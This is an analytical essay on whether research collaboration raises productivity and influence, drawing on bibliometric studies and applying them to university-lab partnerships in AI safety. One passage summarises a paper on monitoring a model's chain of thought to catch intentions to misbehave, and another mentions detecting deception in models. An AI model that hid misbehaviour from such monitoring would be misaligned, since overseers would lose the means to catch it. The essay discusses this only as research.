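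Economists often address this with an instrumental variable, something that changes how much a person collaborates but can't affect their output in any other way. Such variables are hard to find. Lee and Bozeman used the location of a scientist's collaborators, scored from 0 (same work group) to 5 (foreign institution). Ductor (2015) objects in *Does Co-authorship Lead to Higher Academic Productivity?* that foreign contacts can bring new ideas and resources, and so could raise output directly.

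Ductor studied economists who published between 1970 and 2011. He measured how closely each economist's research topics matched those of other people who had written with the economist's earlier co-authors, reasoning that a closer match would make it easier to find a partner. To measure output, he weighted each article by its length and the quality of the journal, then divided by the number of authors.

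Without the instrument, Ductor found, much as the MIT study did, that people produced less when they wrote a larger share of their papers with others. Taken literally, his estimate implies that an economist who switched from writing everything alone to writing everything with others would lose at least 16% of their output. His estimate with the instrument implies that the same switch would multiply their output more than fivefold.

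A fivefold gain is hard to believe. One possible explanation is that the instrument only measures the effect on people whose collaboration depends on such contacts, and few of them switch so completely. Another is that having many similar researchers nearby helps in other ways, such as through better comments on drafts or friendlier referees. Ductor checked whether economists changed their topics to get close to productive people and found no sign of it, but this is only one of the possible routes. The estimate also shrinks by almost half when he measures output over two years instead of five, though it stays positive. Correcting for selection can therefore reverse the sign of the result, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

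Deaths offer a cleaner test because nobody chooses to lose a co-author this way. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the collaborators of 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by a lasting 5% to 8% on average. The losses depended more on working on similar ideas than on physical or social closeness to the star. This is fairly strong evidence that some co-authors make others more productive, but it comes from the loss of eminent scientists. Gaining an ordinary partner probably has a smaller effect.

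A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examined subfields after the early deaths of 452 star life scientists. The stars' collaborators published far fewer papers in those subfields, but everyone else published 8.6% more. A successful partnership may therefore raise its members' output while discouraging outsiders from entering the area. A funder who counts only the partners' papers would miss the loss of outsiders' work. This could matter in AI safety, where a few well-connected people account for many of the links between organisations.

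### Universities working with companies

The studies so far mainly cover academics working with each other. Joint work with companies is hard to judge because firms choose different projects than academics do. If academics publish less when they work with a firm, that may just be because the firm's projects are more practical and offer less to publish.

Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis (2019), in *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, got round this by studying the occasional cases in which two or three teams make roughly the same discovery at about the same time. They collected 33 cases in which at least one academic team had worked with a company and at least one had not. Since the teams in each case had made the same discovery, they had the same opportunities to follow it up. The study tracked later papers and patents by each team's corresponding author, the person who handles correspondence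 about the paper.

Academics who had worked with a company produced 50% more follow-on papers, weighted by citations, and fewer follow-on patents. Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis think the company handled commercial development, which left the academics free to do more science. The gain came from discoveries with both scientific and commercial potential, and from partnerships with established firms rather than start-ups. The academics' other research did not suffer.

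The teams still chose their own partners, so selection could still explain the result. But before the shared discovery, the academics with company partners had published slightly fewer papers than the others, so it is unlikely that they were already more productive. The result also does not seem to come from company money or equipment alone. The 50% figure is rough because it is based on only 33 discoveries, and it mixes the number of papers with their influence because it weights papers by citations. It also measures only the academics' gain and does not show whether the company's researchers might have achieved more on their own.

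The same article also cites contrary evidence from Toole and Czarnitzki (2010), who found that life scientists published 19% fewer papers per year after they became involved in for-profit firms through an American government programme for small businesses. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on who does the commercial work. An academic who helps to run a company has less time for research, while one whose partner already has a commercial department may have more.

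Frontier labs are established firms with their own product teams, so a university group working with one might hope for the more favourable result. This inference comes from other sciences, and it fits some safety topics better than others. Research on making a model follow instructions reliably has obvious scientific and commercial value. A test that might show that the lab's main product is dangerous offers the company much less, so there is less reason to expect a productive division of labour.

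### The cost of coordination

Sharing the work should save time, but people also have to agree on a plan, explain their methods to each other and wait for each other's results, which partly explains the lower fractional output at MIT. Bikard, Murray and Gans cite Perlow's nine-month study of software engineers, who learned from their meetings and conversations but lost a lot of working time when these interrupted them at the wrong moment. In laboratory studies of group creativity, for example, people also forgot ideas or never developed them because someone else was talking, or kept them to themselves for fear of criticism.

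Cummings and Kiesler (2007), also cited in the MIT study, found that projects spread over several universities underperformed unless the participants made a significant effort to coordinate. It would be sensible for a project between a lab and two universities to budget staff time for coordination from the start, because otherwise that time will come out of research.

Some of the loss can be avoided or recovered. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) found in a laboratory experiment that many of the drawbacks of group work shrink when people work separately before coming together. Porac and colleagues (2004) found that the most varied of the research teams they studied had the most trouble with communication and timing, but its output rose a great deal once its members had learned to work together. A funder who judges a varied team after its first year may therefore underestimate how much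 it will produce.

The MIT data also suggest that coordination is more worthwhile when the partners have different skills. Professors lost less output, and their papers were cited more, when they wrote with someone from another department than when they wrote with someone from their own. A university and a frontier lab also have different skills, but they have to deal with contracts, restricted data and different timetables, which the MIT professors, all working on one campus, could mostly ignore.

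Ductor found that economists produced less when their co-authors had more papers with other people, presumably because these co-authors had less time for the shared project. This is a concern in AI safety, where many groups want the attention of the same few researchers at AI companies.

Better communication seems to change whom people work with more than how many. The American research internet became much faster after 1987 and connected to foreign networks soon afterwards. Adams and colleagues found that the share of co-authors from other institutions jumped in papers published between 1990 and 1991, without a matching jump in team size. Scientists appear to have replaced colleagues at their own institutions with partners elsewhere. Adams and colleagues think the faster network was the most likely cause, but they did not test this directly.

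### How partners find each other

Researchers have to find a suitable partner and judge that person's ability before they can share the work. This is hardest for people with few contacts and no publications. Ductor argues that uncertainty about other people's ability and effort leads researchers to collaborate less than would be best for science as a whole, and that policies to encourage joint work make most sense in such cases, for example among junior researchers without a publication record.

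People who move between organisations appear to make it easier to find collaborators. Adams and colleagues found that departments whose recent PhD graduates had gone into industry had a larger share of company co-authors. This link was about twice as strong as the one between graduates who moved abroad and co-authors at foreign institutions, and about ten times as strong as the one between graduates who went to other leading American universities and co-authors there. This is probably because professors already know plenty of people at other American universities, but a former student may be their only good contact in a company.

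The figures do not prove that the graduates made the introductions. The comparison adjusts for the field of research, but a department that does practical research might still both train people for industry and appeal to companies as a partner. Still, the pattern fits AI safety, where academics often move to frontier labs and authors with several affiliations are central to the co-authorship network. A university group without a contact at a lab could reasonably start with its former students.

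Relying on personal contacts favours people at universities that already send graduates to the labs, and a talented newcomer elsewhere may never get a reply. Mentoring programmes try to solve this by choosing newcomers in an open competition and introducing them to mentors.

### What mentoring programmes can claim

SPAR, LASR and several similar programmes draw their mentors from other organisations, as MATS does, while the Anthropic Fellows Program relies mainly on researchers at a single lab. Each programme does much of the searching and screening that newcomers and mentors would otherwise do themselves. Newcomers also get a reference from someone other employers know, which may be worth more to them than the paper.

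The programmes list a lot of published work. One commentator estimated that adding the papers listed by MATS and eight other programmes and groups to the 200 in the Columbia students' map would give a total of 400 to 500. The programmes compile these lists themselves and use full counting, so a participant's university and a mentor's employer can also claim the same papers.

An invented example shows how much such a list can overstate added output. Suppose a programme has 50 participants and lists 60 papers, each with six authors, two of whom were participants. By fractional counting, the participants' share is 60 × 2/6 = 20 papers, or 0.4 each. Now suppose that equally able people who did not take part produced 0.3 papers each over the same period. The programme then added 0.1 papers per participant, or five in total. If supervising reduced the mentors' output by two papers, after counting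 their share of the joint papers, the net gain is three papers.

The numbers are made up, but they illustrate a serious problem. Programmes try to choose the most promising applicants, who are likely to publish anyway. Likewise, a list of former participants who now work at frontier labs shows that the programme chose people the labs wanted, but those people might have been hired without it.

Research on other sciences is of limited help here. At MIT, professors who worked with someone senior to them produced less without writing better papers, and Bikard, Murray and Gans found no evidence that junior scientists benefited from working with established ones. But even the junior scientists in that comparison were professors, and a newcomer has much more to learn. Professors who worked with someone junior to them lost considerably less output than those who worked with someone senior, which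 may give mentors some reassurance.

Ductor's results seem more encouraging, but his main analysis leaves out roughly the first six years of an economist's career, when most people would join a mentoring programme. He found that economists with the best first publications gained more from collaboration than those with the weakest, with estimated effects of 1.72 for the top quarter and 0.72 for the bottom quarter on his logarithmic scale. A rough calculation from his margins of error puts the difference just short of conventional statistical significance, so it is only a weak argument for concentrating on the strongest applicants.

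Showing added output requires a comparison with people who did not take part. The possible comparisons differ a good deal in quality.

| Comparison | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The participants' own output before they joined | Newcomers tend to publish more as they gain experience, with or without a programme |
| All unsuccessful applicants | The programme chose the people it thought stronger |
| Applicants who narrowly missed a place | There may be few of them, and the result applies only to borderline candidates |
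| Finalists who lost a lottery for the last places | The programme needs more good finalists than places, and has to follow the losers as carefully as the winners |

A lottery is the most convincing of these. A programme could admit its clear favourites in the usual way and draw lots only among the finalists it can't choose between. Many of the losers will probably join another programme or find a mentor themselves, so comparing them with the winners shows how much the programme adds to the alternatives people have. That is arguably what its funder should want to know.

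The main difficulty is getting enough people. Suppose 40% of the finalists who lose the lottery publish a safety paper within two years, and the programme raises the share to 60% among winners. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 100 winners and 100 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the programme raised the share only from 50% to 60%, each group would need nearly 400 people. Small programmes would have to combine several years of results or run a lottery together.

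### Checking a claim of higher output

The following procedure needs nothing more than a spreadsheet, the programme's co-operation and some patience.

1. Fix the period and the people before looking at any results. Include participants who published nothing or left early.
2. Get the full list of papers with all their authors, and merge preprints with their later conference versions. Mark the papers that other programmes or employers also claim.
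3. Calculate both counts from everything the participants published in the period, including work they did outside the programme. If the full count rises and the fractional count does not, the participants have longer CVs, but there is no sign yet of more research per person.
4. Ask what the participants would otherwise have done. Use a lottery if there was one, and narrowly unsuccessful applicants if there was not. Without either, treat the number of papers as a description of the programme and not as its effect.
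5. Add the mentors' output to the calculation, together with the time of any staff who organised the work. A programme can help its participants and still reduce the total if it takes too much time from experienced researchers.
6. Allow for delay. Compare the groups again after two or three years, because teams need time to learn to work together and newcomers may publish their best work after they leave.
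7. Divide the added output by the full cost, and compare the result with what the same money would buy elsewhere, such as another year's salary for a researcher who already works well alone.

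## Judging whether joint work has more influence

A joint project that yields fewer papers than its members would have written separately may still be worthwhile if other people use the results more. Researchers usually measure this use by counting citations. In most sciences joint papers receive more citations, but not all of the possible explanations are good reasons for a funder to pay for more collaboration.

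### Teams and elite partners

The best-known evidence comes from *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007), which analysed 19.9 million papers, the earliest from 1955, and 2.1 million American patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. The study's main measure was the average number of citations to papers with two or more authors, divided by the average for papers with one. This ratio rose from 1.7 in 1955 to 2.1 in 2000. By then, a team's paper was also 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

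Papers with exactly two authors received 1.30 times as many citations as solo papers in the 1950s and 1.74 times as many in the 1990s, so larger teams don't fully explain the rise in joint papers' citation advantage.

In artificial intelligence, by contrast, the ratio fell from 2.02 in the first five years of data, which begin in 1968, to 1.21 in the last five, even though the average team grew from 1.6 to 2.4 authors. AI research has changed too much since 2000 for these figures to be a guide to the present, but they are a good reason not to assume that an average for all of science holds in AI safety.

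In *Multi-University Research Teams* (2008), the same three researchers, Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi, studied 4.2 million papers from 662 American universities. The share of science and engineering papers with authors at more than one of these universities quadrupled between 1975 and 2005, to 32.8%. Papers published from 1995 onwards by teams within one university had a 32.7% chance of receiving more citations than average. The chance was 2.9 percentage points higher for teams from two universities, after adjusting for field, team size and year. In the social sciences, the difference was 5.8 points.

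Most of this gain went to elite universities. When both partners were among the top 5% of universities, the chance in science and engineering was 6.2 percentage points higher than for a team within one such university. When both were in the bottom 80%, it was slightly lower than for a team within one of those universities. Papers by a high-ranking and a low-ranking university usually fell between the two universities' own results, but closer to those of the stronger partner. The top 5% of universities took part in about 60% of all two-university papers in science and engineering, and they worked with each other more often than they would have if partners were matched at random.

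If partnerships between universities and frontier labs follow the same pattern, the university should gain more citations than the lab. This is only an inference from American universities two decades ago, and it doesn't tell us what the stronger partner contributes.

### Why joint papers receive more citations

One possible reason is that authors cite themselves. Four people will write more later papers than one person, so they have more chances to cite their earlier work. When Wuchty and colleagues removed these self-citations, the ratio fell from 3.10 to 2.87 in medicine and from 2.30 to 2.13 in biology. Team papers were still cited more in 159 of 171 fields of science and engineering, compared with 167 before. Self-citation therefore explains only a small part of the difference.

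A larger audience is harder to rule out as an explanation for extra citations. Each author can present the paper to different colleagues, students and friends, whose citations still count after self-citations are removed. A stricter test would also exclude citations from everyone at the authors' organisations and from their previous co-authors. A wider audience is a benefit if the work is good, but a funder could also get one by paying for talks and a readable summary.

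Prestige could have a similar effect, because people may be more willing to read a paper if it has a famous author. Jones and colleagues adjusted for university rank but not for authors' reputations. The best-known researchers at a low-ranking university are probably also the most likely to find a partner at Harvard. Papers from such partnerships may therefore be cited more often because of who wrote them.

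The MIT study controls for some of this selection by comparing each professor's joint papers with the same professor's other papers. The joint papers still attracted more citations, so lasting differences in ability can't be the whole explanation. But professors may keep small ideas for themselves and bring in partners for ambitious ones. Working across universities also takes more coordination, which is another reason to reserve it for promising projects. Neither of the large citation studies rules out this kind of selection.

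Citation counts do not measure the money, equipment or data that additional authors usually bring. If joint papers do well because a company supplies computing power, a funder might achieve the same result with a grant for computing power, without a partnership. But if they do well because the company gives access to an unreleased model, no grant can replace the partner.

### Disruption and team size

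A paper can collect many citations by opening a new line of research or by improving an old one. The disruption index is an attempt to distinguish the two. It is based on whether later papers that cite a work also cite the sources on which the work relied. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, write it as

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

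where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite only the work, Nⱼ the number that cite it together with at least one of its sources, and Nₖ the number that cite at least one of its sources but not the work itself. Suppose that 10 later papers cite only the work, 4 cite it with its sources, and 6 cite only the sources. The index is then (10 − 4)/20 = 0.3. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value is supposed to mean that the work has replaced its sources.

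In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 and found that larger teams scored lower. Lin, Li and Wu report in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025) that the result for papers held up in thirteen checks, including comparisons of papers in the same discipline, in the same journal and by the same author. Wu co-wrote both studies.

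Critics argue that the index falls over time for reasons unrelated to originality. The average article in *Nature* cited 7 works in 1970 and 51 in 2020. As reference lists grow, each source appears in more of them, which raises Nₖ. If 26 later papers in the example cited only the sources, instead of 6, the index would drop from 0.3 to 0.15 even though the same 14 papers cited the work in the same way. Teams also grew over these decades, so large teams could look less disruptive because their papers are more recent.

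Petersen and colleagues also object to using percentiles. Most papers have an index close to zero, so a tiny change can move a paper past a large share of the others and look important on a chart. In their own analysis of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, which adjusted for the number of references and citations, the effect of team size was very small and changed from negative to positive at eight authors.

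Lin and colleagues replied that this analysis counted citations for only five years after publication, which is too short for small teams because their work takes longer to gain recognition. Using Petersen's model, they also found that larger teams were more disruptive when they counted five years of citations, but less disruptive when they counted ten or more. They got the same reversal for a single group of 676,831 papers from 2005, so differences between publication years can't explain it. They describe the longer period for this group as twenty years, which can't be right if the citations stop in 2020, as in their main analysis.

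The reply answers well the claim that the result disappears with proper controls, but it doesn't answer the objection that the effect is small. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) also treats the effect of team size as unsettled.

Researchers also disagree about whether science as a whole has become less disruptive. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Three of its five authors also wrote the 2023 paper that made the claim famous, so they are not neutral. But some of the studies use the text of patents or the similarity of car models instead of citations, which makes it less likely that longer reference lists account for the whole reported decline. Even if the decline is real, that doesn't show that large teams caused it.

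The index is currently of little use for AI safety. If it takes ten years to settle, nobody can apply it to a 2023 paper until 2033. Databases also cover the labs' own websites badly, and a paper whose references are missing from a database gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A lab's blog post could therefore rank among the most disruptive works in the field because its references were not recorded.

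### Working at a distance

Many partnerships between labs and outside researchers are spread over several cities. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022), Lin, Frey and Wu found that remote teams were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place. They looked at whether the index was above or below zero, which avoids part of the problem with reference lists, because a larger Nₖ brings the index closer to zero but can't change its sign.

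Petersen and colleagues accept that this is less vulnerable to longer reference lists, but they point to other weaknesses. Members of a large team cite their own earlier papers more, often along with the sources those papers cited, which raises Nⱼ and can turn the index negative. Large teams are also more likely to be spread out. The remote-work study's check adjusted for team size only by separating solo papers from the rest, and for time only by separating papers from before and after 2000. The study's result is a reasonable argument for paying for a few visits, since they are cheap, but a weak one for turning down a good partner in another city.

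### Joint papers in AI research

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of universities, companies and joint teams in AI. It classifies papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020 by whether their authors worked at universities, companies or both. Joint teams were the most likely to produce a paper in the top 10% by citations, followed by company teams.

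The table gives each group's difference from the average after adjusting for team size, year, subfield and the authors' seniority. Citations cover the first three years and are on a logarithmic scale. The novelty score measures how unusual a paper's combination of sources is.

| Team | Citations, before adjustment | Citations, after adjustment | Novelty, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| University and company | 0.263 | 0.156 | 2.0 |
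| Company only | 0.038 | 0.014 | −11.5 |
| University only | −0.225 | −0.170 | 9.5 |

At one point Liang and colleagues write that the advantage of joint teams "goes away" after adjustment, but in their figures it shrinks by only about a third. If those figures use natural logarithms, joint papers received about 63% more citations than university papers before adjustment and about 39% more afterwards.

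Selection probably explains some of the remaining difference. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Among senior researchers, the average h-index was 31 for academics who wrote with companies and 23 for members of university-only teams. Companies therefore seem to work with academics who were already successful, although earlier work with companies may have contributed to that success. Adjusting for the h-index removes only the part of the difference that it captures.

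Who leads the project also matters. In AI, the first author usually does most of the work and the last author usually supervises it. Joint papers with company researchers in both positions were the most likely to be highly cited. Those with academics in both were the least likely, and their share of highly cited papers was falling. But papers with an academic as last author drew on more unusual combinations of sources. An academic who joins a company's project may gain citations but do less original work, while one who brings a company into their own project may gain few citations. In Yamauchi and Katsurai's collection of conference papers, academics led most of the joint work.

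In other comparisons, company involvement also goes with more citations, but the kind of paper that does best varies. According to Yamauchi and Katsurai, Jee and colleagues found that papers by company researchers alone had the most influence, while joint papers were more likely to contain new and important knowledge. That seems to conflict with the novelty scores above, though the two studies may define novelty differently. Färber and Tampakis found that papers with company authors received more citations and more online attention than purely academic ones. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists their sample as 72,000 university papers, 3,800 joint papers and only 1,500 company papers.

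Research from 2025 and 2026 adds little direct evidence. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. But a company can fund a paper without helping to write it, and companies presumably try to fund people who will do well. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another, which may explain part of their lead.

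A 2025 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues followed 143,000 AI researchers, some of whom moved from universities to companies. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, the longer researchers spent in industry, the less cited, disruptive and novel their work became. This is surprising given the strong record of company papers. Companies may hire people at the height of their success, in which case a decline would have followed anyway. Researchers in industry may also do more work that they don't publish. Either way, the finding makes it doubtful that contact with a company by itself raises a researcher's influence.

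There appears to be no published comparison of citations to cross-sector and single-sector papers in AI safety.

### What a company's lead can't show

The most often cited evidence for the influence of company research on AI comes from Strauss and colleagues. The safety papers they analyzed are part of a dataset of 9,439 papers on generative AI. They used fractional counting for both papers and citations.

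| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

These totals cover all generative AI research. Only 255 of the company papers and 438 of the university papers are about safety, so the table doesn't measure influence in AI safety. An appendix gives lower totals for generative AI (1,272 company papers and 3,140 university papers), apparently because it leaves out the safety papers. Adding them gives exactly the totals in the table.

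Average citations per paper varied widely between companies. OpenAI had 278, Anthropic 131 and Google DeepMind 72, but Microsoft had only 32, about the same as the University of Washington's 30. Google DeepMind alone received 58% of the companies' citations. The dataset also lacks the citation count for OpenAI's main paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, so the companies' true lead is larger than the one in the table. But working for a company clearly does not explain that lead on its own.

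Companies' citation lead doesn't show that collaborating with a company helps, because the table compares companies with universities, not joint papers with separate ones. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups. Much of the lead may also come from citations that a partner wouldn't gain. For example, thousands of researchers use GPT models and cite the paper that describes them, but an outside group that helps OpenAI with one experiment won't receive those citations.

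Even a direct comparison would need care. Suppose a lab researcher's papers receive 100 citations on average, a university researcher's 20, and their joint papers 60. Collaborating triples the university researcher's citations per paper but lowers the lab researcher's by 40. If each could have written a separate paper in the same time, the two papers would have had 120 citations in total, twice as many as the joint paper. The university researcher therefore has a good reason to collaborate, but a funder who wants the most citations would prefer the separate papers. The funder might still prefer the joint paper if it answers a question that neither researcher could have answered alone.

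A better study of AI safety would follow academics before and after their first paper with a frontier lab, and compare them with academics who had similar records and topics but no such paper. It should report citations from outside the lab separately. It should also distinguish papers that needed the lab's private models or data from those that didn't, because access to these is the main thing a lab can offer that a university can't get elsewhere.

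### Use by labs and governments

Most safety research is meant to change how people build, test or regulate AI. Citations are a poor measure of that, since a lab can adopt a method without citing anyone and may never use one that a thousand academics have cited. For AI research generally, Liang and colleagues looked at 173 notable models, counting only those that other people had deployed in large projects. In 2022, company teams produced 25 of the leading models and university teams produced 2. No similar list exists for safety methods, so anyone judging a joint project has to look for evidence that people have used its work.

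| Evidence | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A lab cites the paper in its documentation | Someone at the lab knows the work | Whether anyone there uses it |
| A lab publishes results from the method | The lab has used it at least once | Whether the lab chose it because the results looked good |
| A lab uses it on several models in a row | It is part of the lab's routine | Whether the results affect any decision |
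| A lab retrains, restricts or delays a model because of the result | It changed a decision | Whether the lab would have found the problem anyway |

Collaboration could have a large effect that citation studies miss. A co-author inside a lab knows which team would use a method, can adapt it to the lab's software, and can argue for it in meetings that outsiders don't attend. Methodologically minded funders see this as a strong reason to support joint work. But joint work has a selection problem, because a lab may agree to co-write papers mainly about methods it already plans to use. A funder can ask the lab when it decided to adopt the method, and can check whether other labs adopted it too, since they had no part in the project and no paper to promote.

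Adoption doesn't prove that a method makes AI safer. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. A technique that makes a model follow instructions better is commercially useful, so a lab would probably adopt it whatever its effect on safety. Adoption is stronger evidence when the method could hurt the lab commercially, such as a test that can delay a release.

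Government use is easier to find because laws and official guidance are public, but it is just as hard to interpret. Officials may cite a report because it changed their minds or because it supports a decision they have already made. Comparing drafts from before and after the report appeared can help show which. Asking the officials can also help, although they have reasons to present their decisions as evidence-based. Government institutes may also use a method in confidential tests, and the researchers who developed it may never find out.

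### What a rival's signature adds

Some joint documents are meant to influence labs and governments directly by showing that many experts agree. One example, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, argues that reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, can reveal an intention to misbehave. It warns that some ways of training models could make this text less informative, and asks developers to take this into account. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to it, as did people from the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

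Citation counts are an especially misleading measure of influence for papers that competitors sign together. These papers have a large audience from the start, their authors are often famous, and other researchers can cite them in an introduction without relying on any of their results. How much the competitors' agreement supports a claim depends on how likely they would have been to sign if the claim were false.

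Suppose a researcher at one lab has an 80% chance of signing a statement if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The signature is twice as likely if the statement is true, so a reader who started with even odds should give it a probability of 67%. If a researcher at a rival lab has the same chances of signing and judges independently, the second signature doubles the odds again, which raises the probability to 80%. But if the second researcher signs whenever the first does, the reader learns nothing new from the second signature, and the probability should stay at 67%.

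Signatories are rarely fully independent of one another. They read the same papers, attend the same conferences and often used to work together. If forty signatories rely on the same three experiments, their agreement may show that the experiments convinced experts, but it can't make up for a flaw that all forty overlooked.

Rivalry makes joint work more persuasive only where the companies' interests conflict. If OpenAI and Anthropic researchers agree that one company's test is sound, readers have less reason to worry that it was chosen to flatter that company's models. If they agree that governments should spend more on AI safety research, their rivalry makes the claim little more persuasive, because both companies could benefit. The request in the chain-of-thought paper is somewhat more persuasive, since it asks developers to be careful with training methods that might improve their products.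 But the researchers who signed it did not commit their employers to anything.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a notice that contributors don't necessarily share its views, so a lab employee's name on it is weak evidence that the employee accepts any particular claim. The report may still have more influence on governments than any ordinary paper, because countries nominated members of its advisory panel and officials can cite it without appearing to favour one company.

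A joint statement can also change behaviour without adding evidence. A lab may hesitate to give up a useful training method if it expects competitors to keep using it, and public agreement among researchers at these labs could make giving it up easier to propose. But a reader judging whether the statement's claim is true would learn more from a rival lab repeating the experiments on its own models than from another signature.

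## Estimating what commercial secrecy costs joint work

A lab can repeat a rival's experiment only if it knows how the rival did it, and AI companies have commercial reasons to withhold those details. Competitive secrecy, in which a company withholds or delays results because rivals could profit from them, also affects joint work with universities and independent groups. Its effect on joint work is hard to estimate because projects that never start leave no record. The best available evidence on its size comes from other sciences.

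### How secrecy gets in the way

The most obvious effect of secrecy is delay. If a lab holds back a finding for six months, outsiders can't build on it or offer to help with the next step during that time. Some who would have made good partners never find out that the lab was working on their problem.

Secrecy also limits projects that do go ahead. A company may let a university team test a model without disclosing how it trained the model. The team can report that the model misbehaved, but it can't investigate whether particular training data caused the misbehaviour, which may be the more useful question. The contract may also give the company the right to review the paper before publication.

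Researchers who don't know about each other's work may duplicate it. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a study of competition in science, mentions undisclosed dead ends as a cause of wasted effort. Suppose a lab spends three months finding out that a promising way to detect deception in models doesn't work, and tells nobody. If ten outside groups each have a 30% chance of trying the same idea, on average three will try it and, at three months each, waste nine months in total. A two-page note from the lab could prevent most of that waste.

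Outsiders also can't check findings that a company describes only briefly. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a six-page document describing the model and its tests, three weeks after first releasing the model as a "preview". According to Fortune (2025), British lawmakers complained that the card had no substantive detail about external evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as AISI had taken part. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its practices. If AISI tested the model, readers could not learn its findings from the card.

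Secrecy's effect on researchers' choice of topic is the hardest to observe. A doctoral student who needs three papers to graduate can't risk spending a year on one that a company might block, so the student may choose a topic the company is unlikely to object to. The company then has nothing to block, and the choice looks like ordinary scientific interest.

### When it pays to share

A researcher who is thinking of telling a possible partner about unfinished work can compare the expected help with the expected loss. The researcher should share if

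H > p × C

where H is the expected value of the partner's help, p is the added chance that someone else will publish first because of the disclosure, and C is the cost of being overtaken. Only the added chance matters, because a competitor might have finished first anyway.

Suppose a university team values being first with a result at 100 points and would lose 60 of those points if it were overtaken. If it shows a draft to researchers at a frontier lab, it has a 50% chance of getting advice worth 12 points, for an expected gain of 6 points. The team thinks showing the draft raises its chance of being overtaken by 15 percentage points, for an expected loss of 0.15 × 60 = 9 points. The expected loss is larger than the gain, so the team keeps the draft to itself. It would share only if the added risk were below 6/60, or 10%.

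For a company, C can include lost sales as well as lost credit. If the company gains the same 6 points from sharing but would lose 600 if a competitor copied the method, it should refuse whenever sharing raises the risk of copying by more than 1 percentage point. A company and a university can therefore reasonably disagree about the same disclosure.

A lab that weighs only its own gains and losses ignores the benefit to everyone else. Suppose a lab would gain 6 points from sharing a finding but expects to lose 10, so it keeps the finding secret. If sharing would also save outsiders work worth 30 points, secrecy leaves society at least 6 + 30 − 10 = 26 points worse off, and more if part of the lab's loss would have been a competitor's gain. A funder could change the lab's decision by offering a benefit worth slightly more than 4 points, for example by paying for the staff time needed to prepare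 the finding for release.

### What it costs to be overtaken

The best measurements of C come from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, shortly after they submit their paper. The archive keeps the structure hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had finished the same structure before either could see the other's result. About 5% of all projects were in such a race.

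The losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning team's, which gave it 44% of the pair's total. It was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. Most of the citation gap was due to publication in less prestigious journals, since it fell to 4% after Hill and Stein adjusted for where each paper appeared.

In a survey, 822 structural biologists estimated a 27% chance of being overtaken between submission and publication, compared with 3% in the data. They also expected to lose 59% of their citations if overtaken, compared with a measured 21%. In the example above, a team expecting a 59% loss would keep its draft secret. If it used the measured figure, it would expect to lose about 3 points and gain 6 from the help, so it would share the draft. Exaggerated fear of being overtaken could therefore prevent some joint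 work that would benefit everyone involved.

Results also varied widely around the average. After losing a race, scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work, but the loss was 34% for novices and 16% for veterans. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one got 65% of the citations to the two papers, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%. A graduate student in a small safety group therefore has more reason than a famous professor to be cautious with a frontier lab.

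The 21% figure applies to teams that had finished their work, so it may understate the risk of sharing an early idea. Teams that lost a race after their first experiments but before uploading a structure took 1.4 years longer to upload one than teams that lost later. They often used the extra time to add structures and analyse what the protein does, which recovered some of the lost value.

AI safety researchers might lose less than structural biologists, because a protein has one correct structure while two papers on detecting deception can differ greatly. But Hill and Stein measured academic credit, not what a company loses when a rival copies its method. They also suggest that intense competition may reduce collaboration, but they did not measure this.

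### Racing and the quality of results

Researchers who fear being overtaken may also publish before their work is ready. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used each protein's characteristics to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on objective measures of quality, such as the level of detail in the data.

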